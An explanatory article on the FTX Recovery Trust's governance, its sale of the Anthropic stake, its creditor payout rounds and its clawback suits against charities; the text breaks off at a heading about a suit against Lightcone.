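# The FTX Recovery Trust: assets, payouts and clawback lawsuits

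## How the trust was created, who runs it and what it reports

The FTX Recovery Trust is a Delaware trust that holds the remaining assets of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The trust turns those assets into cash, pays FTX's customers and other creditors, and sues people and organisations that received FTX money before the collapse. It appears in some court papers as the Consolidated Wind Down Trust.

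FTX let its customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang started it in 2019, about two years after Bankman-Fried had set up Alameda Research, a firm that traded crypto for its own profit. Alameda could draw almost without limit on deposits that customers thought FTX was keeping safe, and billions of dollars went toward Alameda's debts, venture investments, Bahamian real estate, political donations and charity. In early November 2022, press reports about Alameda's weak balance sheet led customers to try to withdraw far more than FTX had, and on November 8 the exchange stopped most withdrawals.

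On November 11, 2022 (the "petition date"), Bankman-Fried resigned, and FTX Trading Ltd. and its affiliates ("the debtors") filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. One debtor, West Realm Shires Inc., the parent of the American exchange FTX.US, filed three days later. John J. Ray III, a lawyer who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, took over as chief executive. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

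The debtors filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep control of its property while it works out what to pay its creditors. The filing halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the company. The case usually produces a plan that sorts creditors into classes and sets how much each class gets and in what order. Once a judge confirms the plan, it binds every creditor, including those who voted against it. Many companies use Chapter 11 to stay in business, but FTX used it to liquidate. In a liquidation, the plan often transfers the remaining assets to a liquidating trust, which exists only to sell them, pursue lawsuits and pay claims.

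Clawback lawsuits seek to recover money that a debtor paid out before its bankruptcy. The law allows them because a failing company could otherwise favor its friends and its quickest creditors in its last months, leaving everyone else to bear the loss. Some clawbacks target fraudulent transfers, which are payments that the debtor made in order to cheat its creditors, or made while insolvent for too little in return, such as a gift. Others target preferences, which are payments to an existing creditor shortly before the filing, usually within 90 days, that left that creditor better off than the rest. A preference doesn't require dishonesty, so an FTX customer who got nervous and withdrew everything in October 2022 could face a preference claim.

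### From confirmation to the effective date

About a hundred companies had filed for bankruptcy. Ray (2022), in *Supplemental Declaration of John J. Ray III*, sorted all but four of them into four "silos". This grouping helped to organise the case, but it did not last as a way of paying people. The debtors filed a first plan in December 2023 and revised it several times. Creditors voted until August 16, 2024, and Judge John T. Dorsey held the final hearing on October 7. The next day, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware issued its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, known as the confirmation order.

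The court found that FTX's assets and debts were "so scrambled" that separating them would cost too much and hurt all creditors. It therefore approved "substantive consolidation", which treats most of the debtors as a single company with one pot of assets and one list of debts. A creditor who was owed the same debt by five FTX companies now has one claim, against the trust. The legal test for consolidation comes from *In re Owens Corning*, a 2005 appeals court decision.

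A Bahamian subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, stayed outside the merger because it was already in liquidation there. Cambridge (2025), one of the company's three liquidators, told the Bahamian court in *Twenty-Eighth Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge* that they too had seen no realistic prospect of untangling its affairs from the rest of FTX. Under a settlement of December 2023, the two sides pooled their assets, and customers of the international exchange could choose which side would handle their claims. The Bahamas was chosen by 43,202 customers, and the trust sends the liquidators the money to pay them at the same rate and on the same day as everyone else.

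Every class that could vote accepted the plan. Customers had a reason to vote yes that had little to do with its merits, though. FTX (2024), in the August 2 version of the plan, promised not to bring preference claims against any customer who voted in favour and agreed to the stated size of their own claim. The promise did not have to cover insiders, FTX employees, people who may have known about the misuse of deposits, or customers who got special permission to withdraw while FTX was refusing others. The court approved the bargain as fair, on the ground that it spared the debtors a mass of slow and uneconomic lawsuits. (The plan that it confirmed was a revision of September 30, with changes that the court described as clarifying.)

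After the plan was confirmed, the trust could not be created until the settlements with the US tax authority and the Bahamian liquidators were in force and the debtors had set aside money for unpaid professional fees. It also could not be created while a court had the confirmation order on hold. On December 16, 2024, the debtors announced that the plan would take effect on January 3, 2025. January 3 is the "effective date", and the FTX Recovery Trust's court filings give it as the date the trust was created.

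### What the trust took over

On the effective date, the debtors' cash, cryptocurrency, investments and legal claims passed to the trust automatically, free of liens. The trust also became responsible for paying claims under the plan, but it is not FTX's successor in the ordinary sense and is not liable for what FTX did before that date. Creditors are the trust's beneficiaries. They cannot sell their interests in it, but they can and do sell their underlying claims against FTX.

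The trust received the debtors' legal claims and the exclusive right to enforce them. It replaced the debtors in pending suits, including "adversary proceedings", which are lawsuits inside the bankruptcy case. One of these was a 2023 suit by Alameda Research Ltd. and another FTX company against Kives and other defendants. The plan's confirmation does not stop the trust from suing over matters the plan did not mention. The plan's releases protect the people who ran the bankruptcy but do not cover conduct before the bankruptcy filing, so claims against FTX's former managers survived.

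The trust has some leverage over defendants who are also creditors. Under the plan, anyone holding money that the trust could recover gets no payment on their own claim until the dispute is over. Most of what the trust wins goes into a general pool for creditors, but recoveries from customers go first to the other customers of the same exchange.

### Who makes the decisions

The plan administrator runs the trust day to day. FTX named Ray to the post in the plan, and he still held it in May 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX creditors poised to receive $5B by May 30*. He decides which claims to contest or accept, and he picks the payment dates. He can settle a disputed claim without telling the court. A separate contract, the plan administration agreement, sets his pay. He owes the trust fiduciary duties, but he is personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

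The Wind Down Board oversees Ray and consists of him, as administrator, and up to eight other people. The plan gave seats to two of the Bahamian liquidators, Brian Simms and Peter Greaves, to one director chosen by creditors' committees (the "appointed director"), and to the directors already on the debtors' board, with room for at most five of them. The debtors' board at the start of the bankruptcy had included Joseph J. Farnan, a former chief judge of the federal district court in Delaware. Under the trust agreement, a majority of the board fills most vacancies, and the board also chooses any successor to Ray. Chief executives often sit on their company's board too, but Ray's seat means the creditors' main check has to come from outside the board.

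It comes from a three-member advisory committee. The official creditors' committee in the bankruptcy and an unofficial group of large customers jointly picked its members, one of whom is the appointed director. Members normally cannot be current or former FTX creditors themselves, and they owe duties to all creditors. They receive "reasonable and customary" pay and can hire two law firms and a financial adviser at the trust's expense. The board and Ray must consult them on material decisions, including:

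- the size of reserves and the timing of payments
- starting and settling lawsuits
- selling crypto and venture investments
- changes to the trust's budget or to Ray's terms of employment

The committee's role is consultative, so it can delay a proposal but not veto it. If the appointed director votes against a proposal and a majority of the committee also objects, the director can send a written objection within one business day. The board must then wait seven days, during which the committee can take the matter to court. If it does not, the board goes ahead. The committee disbands and the appointed director leaves the board once general unsecured creditors have received everything they are owed with interest.

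### What still needs a judge

Chief Judge Karen B. Owens succeeded Dorsey on the case, but much of what the trust does never comes before her. The confirmation order lets the board bring, settle or abandon lawsuits, and lets the trust hire and pay lawyers, without court approval.

The largest exception is the disputed claims reserve, the cash that the trust holds back in case contested claims turn out to be valid. The trust could not pay anybody until the court had set the size of this reserve. On June 18, 2026, after the trust had worked through thousands of claims, the court let it cut the reserve by $600 million (Sullivan, 2026, *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction*). Owens also settles disputes about ambiguous wording in the plan and hears any objection from the advisory committee.

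One episode shows that her role is more than a formality. In July 2025 the trust asked for permission to apply special procedures to creditors in countries where crypto payments may be illegal. Those creditors could lose their claims under the procedures. According to Cambridge, Owens questioned the timing at a hearing on October 23, indicating that forfeiture should wait until the very end of the case because cryptocurrency law keeps changing. The trust withdrew the request on November 3 but kept the right to try again. In the Bahamian process alone, 2,187 customers with verified claims worth $31.6 million were waiting for a decision.

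### Reports, cash and professional fees

Before the plan took effect, an official committee of creditors oversaw the debtors, which filed monthly reports. The committee dissolved on the effective date, except for some unfinished business. The administrator now files a quarterly "post-confirmation report" for each open case, using a standard form from the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that monitors bankruptcies. The form covers cash paid out and progress in paying each type of creditor, but has no line for cash on hand.

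Anyone can also follow the court docket, which was still growing in September 2026. ElevenFlo (2026), a service that tracks bankruptcy cases, listed a hearing for September 17 and entries numbered above 36,200. Many of the latest entries were notices that claims had been transferred, often with the seller's name hidden.

The trust announces its payments in press releases. It announced a $1.6 billion round for September 2025 (FTX Recovery Trust, 2025) and one of about $2.2 billion for March 31, 2026 (FTX Recovery Trust, 2026). The trust also files Form 13F with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. Large investment managers use this form to list their US-traded shares each quarter, so it leaves out cash, directly held cryptocurrency and stakes in private companies.

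These sources give much better information about money leaving the trust than about money still in it. For instance, the $600 million cut to the reserve lowered the amount of cash the trust must hold back, but nobody can calculate the trust's total balance from that figure.

Professional fees are even harder to follow, and they matter to creditors because the trust covers its running costs before it pays out what remains. During the bankruptcy, lawyers and advisers had to apply to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware for their fees, and an independent examiner, Katherine Stadler, reviewed the requests. The court ended that requirement for work done after the plan was confirmed. The fee section of the quarterly form likewise covers fees from before confirmation. The debtors filed a budget for the trust with the plan, but the trust can revise it after consulting the advisory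 committee.

The Bahamian side is more open, since the liquidators need approval for their fees from both a creditors' committee and a judge. Cambridge reported that FTX Digital Markets paid $88.8 million in professional fees in the year to September 30, 2025, including $14.7 million for legal work. It paid customers $419.8 million over the same period, so fees were about 21 cents for every dollar paid to customers. It ended the year with $7.8 million in cash. These figures can't substitute for the trust's own, because the liquidators were checking tens of thousands of mostly small claims, while the trust has far more assets and many more lawsuits.

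Outsiders cannot attend board meetings or see why Ray settled a particular claim for a particular amount. But the trust must preserve FTX's records and give 60 days' public notice before destroying any, which gives outsiders some protection against the loss of evidence.

### The appeal against the plan

Kihyuk Nam and others appealed the confirmation order to the federal district court in Delaware. The trust did not yet exist when the bankruptcy court issued the order, but it had replaced the debtors as the opposing party by the time the district court ruled, and the case became *Nam v. FTX Recovery Trust*.

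The appellants lost on August 22, 2025, when Ambro (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, summarily upheld the confirmation order in less than two pages. In an appeal of this kind, the judge accepts the bankruptcy judge's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong, but considers questions of law afresh. Ambro left both the findings and the legal conclusions in place. He relied on the trust's brief and the bankruptcy court's reasoning, and did not describe the appellants' arguments. The ruling therefore keeps the plan in force but offers little guidance on any particular objection to it.

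Ambro, an appeals court judge sitting in the district court for this case, had written the *Owens Corning* opinion on which the merger of the FTX companies was based. By the time he ruled, the trust had made two rounds of payments, in February and May 2025. The confirmation order let the trust pay creditors during an appeal unless a court told it to stop.

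## Selling the Anthropic shares and paying creditors

In 2024, the debtors sold all their shares in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The trust received the proceeds on the effective date but never owned any of the shares, so FTX's creditors gained nothing when Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars.

### How the debtors sold the stake

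Alameda committed $500 million to Anthropic, then a little-known company, in October 2021. The investment converted into about 44.54 million preferred shares in a 2022 funding round, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the crypto news site Decrypt. The shares initially made up 13.56% of Anthropic. By 2024 they made up 7.84%, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The percentage fell because Anthropic had issued shares to new investors, not because FTX had sold any. Anthropic had also become much more valuable by then.

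In February 2024 the debtors asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell their Anthropic stake. Anthropic's latest fundraising had valued the company at around $18 billion, which made the stake worth about $1.4 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. The debtors wanted to be able to sell the shares in pieces, at different times and by different means, and planned to time the sales around Anthropic's fundraising. The court approved the request that month.

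They filed papers for the first sale on March 22 and set an April 1 deadline for objections. Twenty-four buyers took about $884 million of stock. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. ATIC is associated with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. The trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had his first job, spent nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity bought almost 1.5 million shares for just over $44 million. These purchases work out at roughly $30 a share, so the first sale must have covered about 29.5 million shares.

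That left about 15 million shares, which the debtors sold within a few months for around $450 million, again at roughly $30 each. The venture capital firm G Squared was the largest buyer. The two sales together raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $17 billion, slightly less than in its last funding round.

The Ford Foundation was among the buyers too, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. She writes that Jane Street spent the entire $1.34 billion, but the court papers contradict this.

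### What the stake would be worth now

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026, and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Basis Desk values FTX's former stake at $43.28 billion at the closing price, about 32 times what the debtors got for it.

The $43.28 billion figure is consistent with a price of $97.17 per share after adjusting for a stock split. Without that adjustment, 44.54 million shares would come to only $4.3 billion. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic split each of its Class A and Class N shares into ten, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reported. FTX had held preferred shares, which belong to neither class, but preferred shares normally convert into common stock when a company goes public, at a ratio that adjusts for any split.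 FTX's old holding would therefore have become about 445 million shares. Adjusted for the split, the debtors sold at about $3 per share.

EconoTimes reached a much larger figure, $117.6 billion, by multiplying 7.84% by a hypothetical valuation of $1.5 trillion, but warned that this left out any dilution after 2024. That dilution was large. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the public offering alone, according to Anthropic (2026), and existing shareholders supplied only about 24 million of them, according to the pricing notice from Anthropic (2026). The rest were new shares, amounting to roughly two and a half times FTX's whole former stake. Anthropic had also raised money several times between 2024 and the offering.

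At the close of the first day of trading, FTX's old shares would have made up 2.5% to 3.3% of Anthropic, depending on which report of the company's total value is used. The Straits Times put it at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used a lower figure for the same closing price. The figures probably differ in whether they count stock options and other shares that employees have yet to receive. The $43.28 billion estimate depends only on the number of shares and their price, so this difference doesn't affect it.

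It is still a paper value. A block of 445 million shares is about 40% as large as the entire public offering, and selling it quickly would probably have pushed the price down.

### Whether the debtors sold too early

Bankman-Fried thinks they did. He criticised the bankruptcy's administrators over the sale in a *New York Times* interview in November 2026, as Grigera Naón reports. Some of his defenders had made a broader complaint before the sale. In a January 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, friends and colleagues of his parents argued that the estate already had enough to repay everyone with interest. Ray's figures from September 2023 showed $6.7 billion of assets against $10.6 billion of debts, but he had counted only the assets that were easiest to sell. The commentary added venture investments and lesser-known tokens. (It also seems to have used the undiluted 13.56% for Anthropic,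 which gave $2.5 billion. The right figure was about $1.4 billion.)

Customers who asked for their deposits back in 2022 and could not get them suffered a loss, even if the company's start-up investments did well later. The commentary was still right that the uncounted assets would matter.

One argument for selling the shares is that creditors had claims for fixed sums. If the shares had collapsed, creditors would have borne the loss, but a large enough gain would have gone partly to others. The people managing a bankrupt company owe their duties to its creditors, and most of FTX's creditors had never chosen to invest in an AI start-up. Anthropic was also private, and Basis Desk says the estate was constrained by transfer restrictions. These would have made it very difficult to give shares to thousands of customers and let each decide when to sell.

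The price is also some evidence that buyers didn't expect the shares to rise thirtyfold in under three years. The first sale drew two dozen buyers, including several of the world's most sophisticated investors, and they paid a little less than the last funding round had implied. If they had expected such a rise, competition among them should have driven the price up.

The debtors can be criticised more fairly for keeping none of the shares than for not keeping all of them. They had asked for flexibility over timing, then sold the whole stake within months. The $1.34 billion from the sale was about an eighth of the payments the trust had announced by July 2026, so most of the money for creditors came from elsewhere. Keeping a tenth of the shares would have meant giving up about $134 million in cash in 2024, and that tenth would have been worth $4.3 billion at Anthropic's first close. The gamble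 would have been small relative to the size of the estate, but it would have been with other people's money, and nobody in 2024 could have known that it would pay off.

The plan sets the order in which the extra billions would have been paid out. Creditors are first owed the value of their claims on the petition date, then interest at 9% a year. Next is a supplemental fund for customers and crypto lenders. The fund exists because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US markets regulator with a $4 billion claim, agreed to be paid after those creditors and to pass on to them whatever it collected. Preferred shareholders, mostly investment firms that had backed FTX, rank behind the creditors. The plan cancelled the ordinary shares, including Bankman-Fried's, so he would have received nothing.

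The trust has estimated potential claims at $16 billion. If all of them proved valid, paying them with four years of simple interest and filling the supplemental fund would take roughly $26 billion. An estate with $43 billion of Anthropic stock and its other assets could have covered that and a large tax bill, with a great deal left over. Customers would have received more than they did, but much of the windfall would have gone to others. Nobody would have agreed to this plan, however, if the estate had still held the shares. Customers would have had strong reason to fight for the present value of their crypto, and shareholders to resist them, because tens of billions of dollars would have been at stake.

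The debtors' other early sales had more mixed results. In 2023 they sold a stake in Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, for the $200,000 that FTX had paid. SpaceX later reportedly agreed to buy the company at a $60 billion valuation. In 2024 they sold between 25 and 30 million tokens of Solana, a cryptocurrency, at about $64 each. The price reached $293.31 in January 2025, but these tokens were "locked", meaning that their owner could not freely trade them until later dates. By November 20, 2026, Solana was at $68.50, according to Basis Desk. A holder who had waited more than two years would have gained about 7%, less than the interest that creditors were owed over the same time.

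### The order of payment

After covering its running costs, the trust pays certain priority debts, such as some taxes, and then the ordinary creditors. Customers of the international exchange are in Class 5A and customers of FTX.US are in Class 5B. Class 6A covers general unsecured creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid bills, and Class 6B covers people who lent crypto to FTX. Class 7, the "convenience" class, is for claims of $50,000 or less. The trust paid these claims first, each in a single payment with interest, because that is cheaper than sending instalments to a huge number of small creditors.

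To be paid, a customer must verify their identity, submit tax forms and sign up with one of three payment companies: BitGo, Kraken or Payoneer. By signing up, the customer irrevocably gives up the right to receive cash directly from FTX. Someone who has bought a claim must also wait for a 21-day notice period to pass without objection.

The trust had announced five rounds of payments by the end of July 2026:

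| Round | Payment date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 18, 2025 | $800 million to $1.2 billion (press figures) |
| 2 | May 30, 2025 | More than $5 billion |
| 3 | September 30, 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| 4 | March 31, 2026 | About $2.2 billion |
| 5 | July 31, 2026 | About $900 million |

The first amount is uncertain. Blockworks reported $800 million, while other outlets gave figures of up to $1.2 billion. One possible explanation is that the higher number covers everyone in the convenience class, including people who had not yet finished their paperwork. The first round went only to that class. The larger creditors had to wait until May 2025, and the trust's announcements show how their recoveries then built up:

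| Share of petition-date claim paid so far | After May 2025 | After September 2025 | After March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International customers (5A) | 72% | 78% | 96% |
| US customers (5B) | 54% | 95% | 100% |
| Unsecured creditors and crypto lenders (6A, 6B) | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| Convenience claims (7) | 120% | 120% | 120% |

The larger creditors listed at 100% have recovered their original dollar claims but are still waiting for interest. After March 2026, international customers were the only group in the table still below 100%, at 96%.

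FTX (2026) announced the fifth round on July 17. It was much larger than necessary to close that gap. The fourth round paid international customers 18% of their claims and cost $2.2 billion, including payments to everyone else, so the 4% needed to close the gap should have cost less than $500 million. At least $400 million of the fifth round was therefore probably for interest or for claims that had only recently become payable.

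Preferred shareholders are paid by a special trust under a settlement with the debtors, which gives them 18% of certain assets that the US government seized in the criminal case, up to $230 million. Shareholders normally come last, but the settlement meant they could receive money before customers had all their interest. The FTX Recovery Trust set May 29, 2026, as the date of their first payment, for holders who had proved their ownership and identity by April 30. The $11.02 billion forfeiture order against Bankman-Fried personally is separate, as EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) explains.

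### What "paid in full" means for a customer with one bitcoin

Suppose a customer had one bitcoin on FTX when it collapsed. US bankruptcy law converts claims into dollars as of the petition date, and the debtors' court-approved price for bitcoin on that day was $16,871.63. This puts the customer in the convenience class, which pays 120% of the claim, or about $20,246.

On November 20, 2026, one bitcoin cost $58,787, so the payment would have bought about a third of one. A customer who was paid in the first round and immediately bought bitcoin would have got back only about a fifth of the original coin, because the price was then around $95,000.

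Many customers objected to this method because crypto prices were very low when FTX failed, and they argued that the coins had been theirs all along. But the estate did not have one bitcoin for every bitcoin that customers thought they owned. Using the prices of a single day also lets the court compare a bitcoin holder's claim with that of a supplier or somebody who kept dollars on the exchange. If the court had used later prices, holders of the coins that rose most would have taken a bigger share of the same assets, leaving less for everyone else. If crypto had kept falling after 2022, the rule would have protected those same customers who objected to it.

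### Money held back

If a contested claim proves valid, the trust uses the disputed claims reserve to give the creditor the same share that others in the class have already received. If the claim fails, that cash becomes available to the other creditors. Cutting the reserve therefore lets the trust pay creditors sooner, but it doesn't add to the estate's assets.

The court allowed a $1.9 billion cut in 2025, before the September round. The $600 million cut of June 18, 2026, came six weeks before the fifth round and equals two-thirds of that round's payout, so it was probably an important source of the money.

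Creditors in countries where paying them may be illegal are also waiting. The trust's July 2025 request for special procedures listed 49 such jurisdictions, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Creditors there held 5% of the estimated $16 billion in potential claims, or about $800 million, and Chinese creditors held 82% of that, according to The Block's *FTX Recovery Trust says payouts may be forfeited in 'restricted' jurisdictions* (2025).

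The trust proposed to hire lawyers in each jurisdiction to find out whether it could legally pay creditors there. If the lawyers could not confirm that it could, the trust would notify those creditors and ask the court to declare the jurisdiction restricted. Creditors would have 45 days to object. If nobody objected, or if the judge overruled the objections, creditors there would lose their payments and the trust would share the money among the other creditors. Until then, their claims would count as disputed.

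Under this arrangement, creditors elsewhere would profit if payments to China were found illegal. One FTX creditor, probably based in China, promised on social media to object "at every stage". *FTX Trust Too Early On Ch. 11 Claim Jurisdiction Rules* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that Owens called the trust's request premature in October 2025. The trust then withdrew the request, which left the affected creditors unpaid but with their claims intact.

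## Recovering FTX money from charities

*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* puts FTX's explicitly philanthropic giving from 2021 onward at about $190 million. That included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which raises money for other charities, and $5 million for Ought, which tries to use AI to make people wiser. FTX also authorised agents to make grants on their own initiative, with limited oversight.

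By January 2023, Ray was asking for donations back. Some recipients had already spent theirs, and the gifts were hard to add up because they had come through so many sources and agreements, according to AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (2023). Most of these charities probably did not know that FTX was a fraud, but that gives them only limited protection because fraudulent transfer law depends mainly on the donor's intentions and finances.

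### What the trust has to prove

To take back a gift, the trust must prove three things:

1. The gift came out of a debtor's property. The usual test is whether the money would have been part of the bankruptcy estate if the debtor had not given it away.
2. The debtor gave it within the look-back period. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers the two years before the petition date. Section 544 also lets the trust use state law, and Delaware's version reaches back four years.
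3. The gift was fraudulent in one of two senses. In actual fraud, the debtor meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. In constructive fraud, the debtor was insolvent, or close to it, and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Its motives don't matter.

Section 550 then lets the trust recover the money, or its value, from the recipient, so a charity that has already spent its grant still has to repay it from other funds.

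Constructive fraud is often the simpler way to challenge a gift. A donor gets little or nothing back by definition, so the dispute is mostly about whether the donor was insolvent at the time. Actual fraud doesn't depend on insolvency, but the trust has to show what the people in charge intended. Because few of them admit to fraud, courts often infer intent from "badges of fraud", which are warning signs such as a secret payment or a payment to a relative.

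### How a charity can defend itself

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that it gave the debtor value in exchange. A caterer who served lunch at FTX's offices could readily use this defense. Even if a charity used its grant well, the value went to the people it helped, and FTX's creditors can't collect it. The charity could argue that FTX got good publicity in return, but the trust's theory is that this publicity helped keep the fraud going.

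Second-hand recipients have another defence. Someone who received FTX money from a charity can keep it if they gave something of value in return, acted in good faith and didn't know that the original payment could be challenged. A researcher who did paid work for the charity would have a decent case.

The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 also gives charities some protection. It generally shields a bankrupt person's gifts to charity from constructive fraud claims if they total no more than 15% of that year's income. But the Act covers only gifts from "natural persons", which excludes companies like Alameda, and it doesn't protect against claims of actual fraud.

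Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, has suggested extending the Act to gifts from companies and foundations. Another commenter in the same online discussion replied that this wouldn't have helped FTX's grantees much, because the estate could still allege actual fraud. Congress would also have to set a limit that suited both a grocery chain with thin profit margins and a technology company.

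### The Goodly Institute case

The Goodly Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI, received $500,000 on March 8, 2022, and another $185,000 on October 17, less than four weeks before the petition date. Four of the debtors sued it on November 8, 2024, and the trust later took over the case. Goodly asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit.

On February 27, 2026, Owens let five of the six counts against Goodly go ahead in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. She did not find that Goodly owes anything. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether those facts would support a valid claim, so the trust still has to prove its allegations.

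#### Whose money it was

Goodly pointed out that its grants had come from FTX Philanthropy, which was not one of the debtors. This was a serious argument because the federal appeals court that covers Delaware had held in a 2020 case, *NewStarcom*, that a payment by a non-debtor does not create liability for a fraudulent transfer.

Owens replied that the trust, unlike the plaintiffs in *NewStarcom* and similar cases, had alleged facts suggesting that a debtor's assets had moved. Bankman-Fried was FTX Philanthropy's sole member, and he and other FTX insiders sat on its board. He had announced that FTX would give the organization at least 1% of its fees, but most of the organization's money came from Alameda, mixed with customers' deposits. The organization stopped operating when FTX collapsed. The trust also alleged that both times, the money left the debtors, passed through FTX Philanthropy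 and reached Goodly on the same day.

Owens found that together these facts could make each grant "a single integrated transaction" that moved the debtors' property to Goodly. They could also make FTX Philanthropy the debtors' alter ego, meaning that a court would treat them as one, and FTX Philanthropy's gifts as the debtors' own, because nobody had run them separately in practice.

Owens only assumed for now that the trust can use the alter ego doctrine in this way, and Goodly has reserved the right to argue that it cannot. It is also unclear whose account the $500,000 came from. The trust's lawyers said it came directly from a debtor's bank account, but the complaint mentions only a "Prime Trust – FTX account" and doesn't name the holder. If the trust can show that a debtor held the account, it will need the alter ego theory much less.

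If FTX Philanthropy was a genuinely separate charity that received the debtors' money and passed it on, Goodly could also try to claim the protection for second-hand recipients.

#### How a donation could further a fraud

Goodly also argued that the trust had not connected the grants to the fraud. The court requires a plaintiff to explain how a payment helped the fraud, not just prove that a fraudster made it during the fraud.

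Owens accepted an explanation with several steps. Donations made Bankman-Fried look like a do-gooder. His reputation helped to hide the fraud and encouraged outsiders to invest in FTX and do business with it. Their money helped the company grow, and growth was his plan for filling the hole left by the missing deposits. She acknowledged that the complaint did not spell all of this out, but thought that it was "not difficult to understand". (In an earlier ruling on FTX's purchase of the company Embed, the court found no such explanation of how the deal had furthered the fraud.)

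This reasoning could apply to almost any gift from FTX Philanthropy, since the trust alleges the same motive for all of them. It is more convincing for the donations as a group than for any single one. A $185,000 grant to a little-known institute can't have done much for Bankman-Fried's image by itself, and Goodly may be able to show that the people who approved it were thinking about research. Owens noted that a donation could serve a legitimate business purpose, but saw nothing in the complaint to suggest that these donations did.

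#### Why the unjust enrichment claim failed

The trust's sixth count was for unjust enrichment, a claim that it would be wrong for Goodly to keep the money. Under Delaware law, the trust had to show that Goodly gained, that the debtors lost, that the gain and loss were connected, that nothing justified the gain, and that no other legal remedy was available.

Goodly argued that its gain had no direct connection to the debtors' loss, because FTX Philanthropy had made the grants. Owens rejected this for the same reasons as before, but she agreed with Goodly that the trust had not shown a lack of justification. The complaint described the misconduct of FTX's insiders in detail but accused Goodly only of accepting donations. Delaware courts sometimes allow these claims against innocent recipients, but only if keeping the benefit would be unconscionable.

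The trust had not responded to Goodly's point about its own innocence. It cited an earlier case in which the plaintiff had used the same facts for both kinds of claim, but Owens noted that the defendants in that case had never argued that they were innocent.

She gave the trust 30 days to ask for permission to amend the claim. Losing it for good would matter little if the trust won on the other counts, because all six concern the same $685,000. No trial or settlement appears to have followed so far.

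### What the debtors had already recovered

The debtors had already collected most of the charity money publicly known to have been returned before the trust existed. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) gives the best overview. The court appointed Cleary in March 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. The debtors' main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gave him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. The firm had started with the largest donations, moved on to the next largest, and then worked with a second firm on smaller ones. It concluded that the smallest would probably cost more to pursue than they would bring in.

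By May 2024 the debtors had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. If FTX gave away $190 million, they had recovered more than a third of it, a high share given that many recipients had already spent the money.

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed projects such as 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In December 2023, *EV updates* announced that the two had paid the debtors $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 and the American one paid $22.54 million. Habryka had spotted the American payment in the court records before the judge approved it, and *Habryka's quick takes* called it a "$22.5 million settlement".

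The debtors dropped their claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on Habryka's post thought the charity had much better defences for those years. The 2018 gifts, which made up nearly all of that money, were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it is harder to show that Alameda was insolvent that early. The commenter thought the charity probably had no viable defence for the 2022 money.

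Effective Ventures had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The charities still repaid all the FTX money they had received in 2022.

The debtors told the court that it would be uneconomical to pursue many of the smaller groups that had received FTX money through the American charity, and that some of these groups might have extra defences. A small organisation was therefore safer from a clawback claim if its grant had come through Effective Ventures rather than directly from FTX.

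Stanford University, where both of Bankman-Fried's parents taught law, agreed in September 2023 to return its FTX gifts (Pollard and Randles, 2023), which totaled $5.5 million (Digital Money Box, *FTX Lawsuit Prompts Stanford University to Return $5.5 Million in Gifts*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

The Center for AI Safety, best known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, was less cooperative. It had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The debtors spoke to the center by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, but it refused to explain what had happened to the money. It did not answer a formal request on October 10. On October 25 the debtors asked the court to help them get documents and information from the center, according to PYMNTS's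 *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). They had not sued to recover the money at that point.

### The suit against Lightcone

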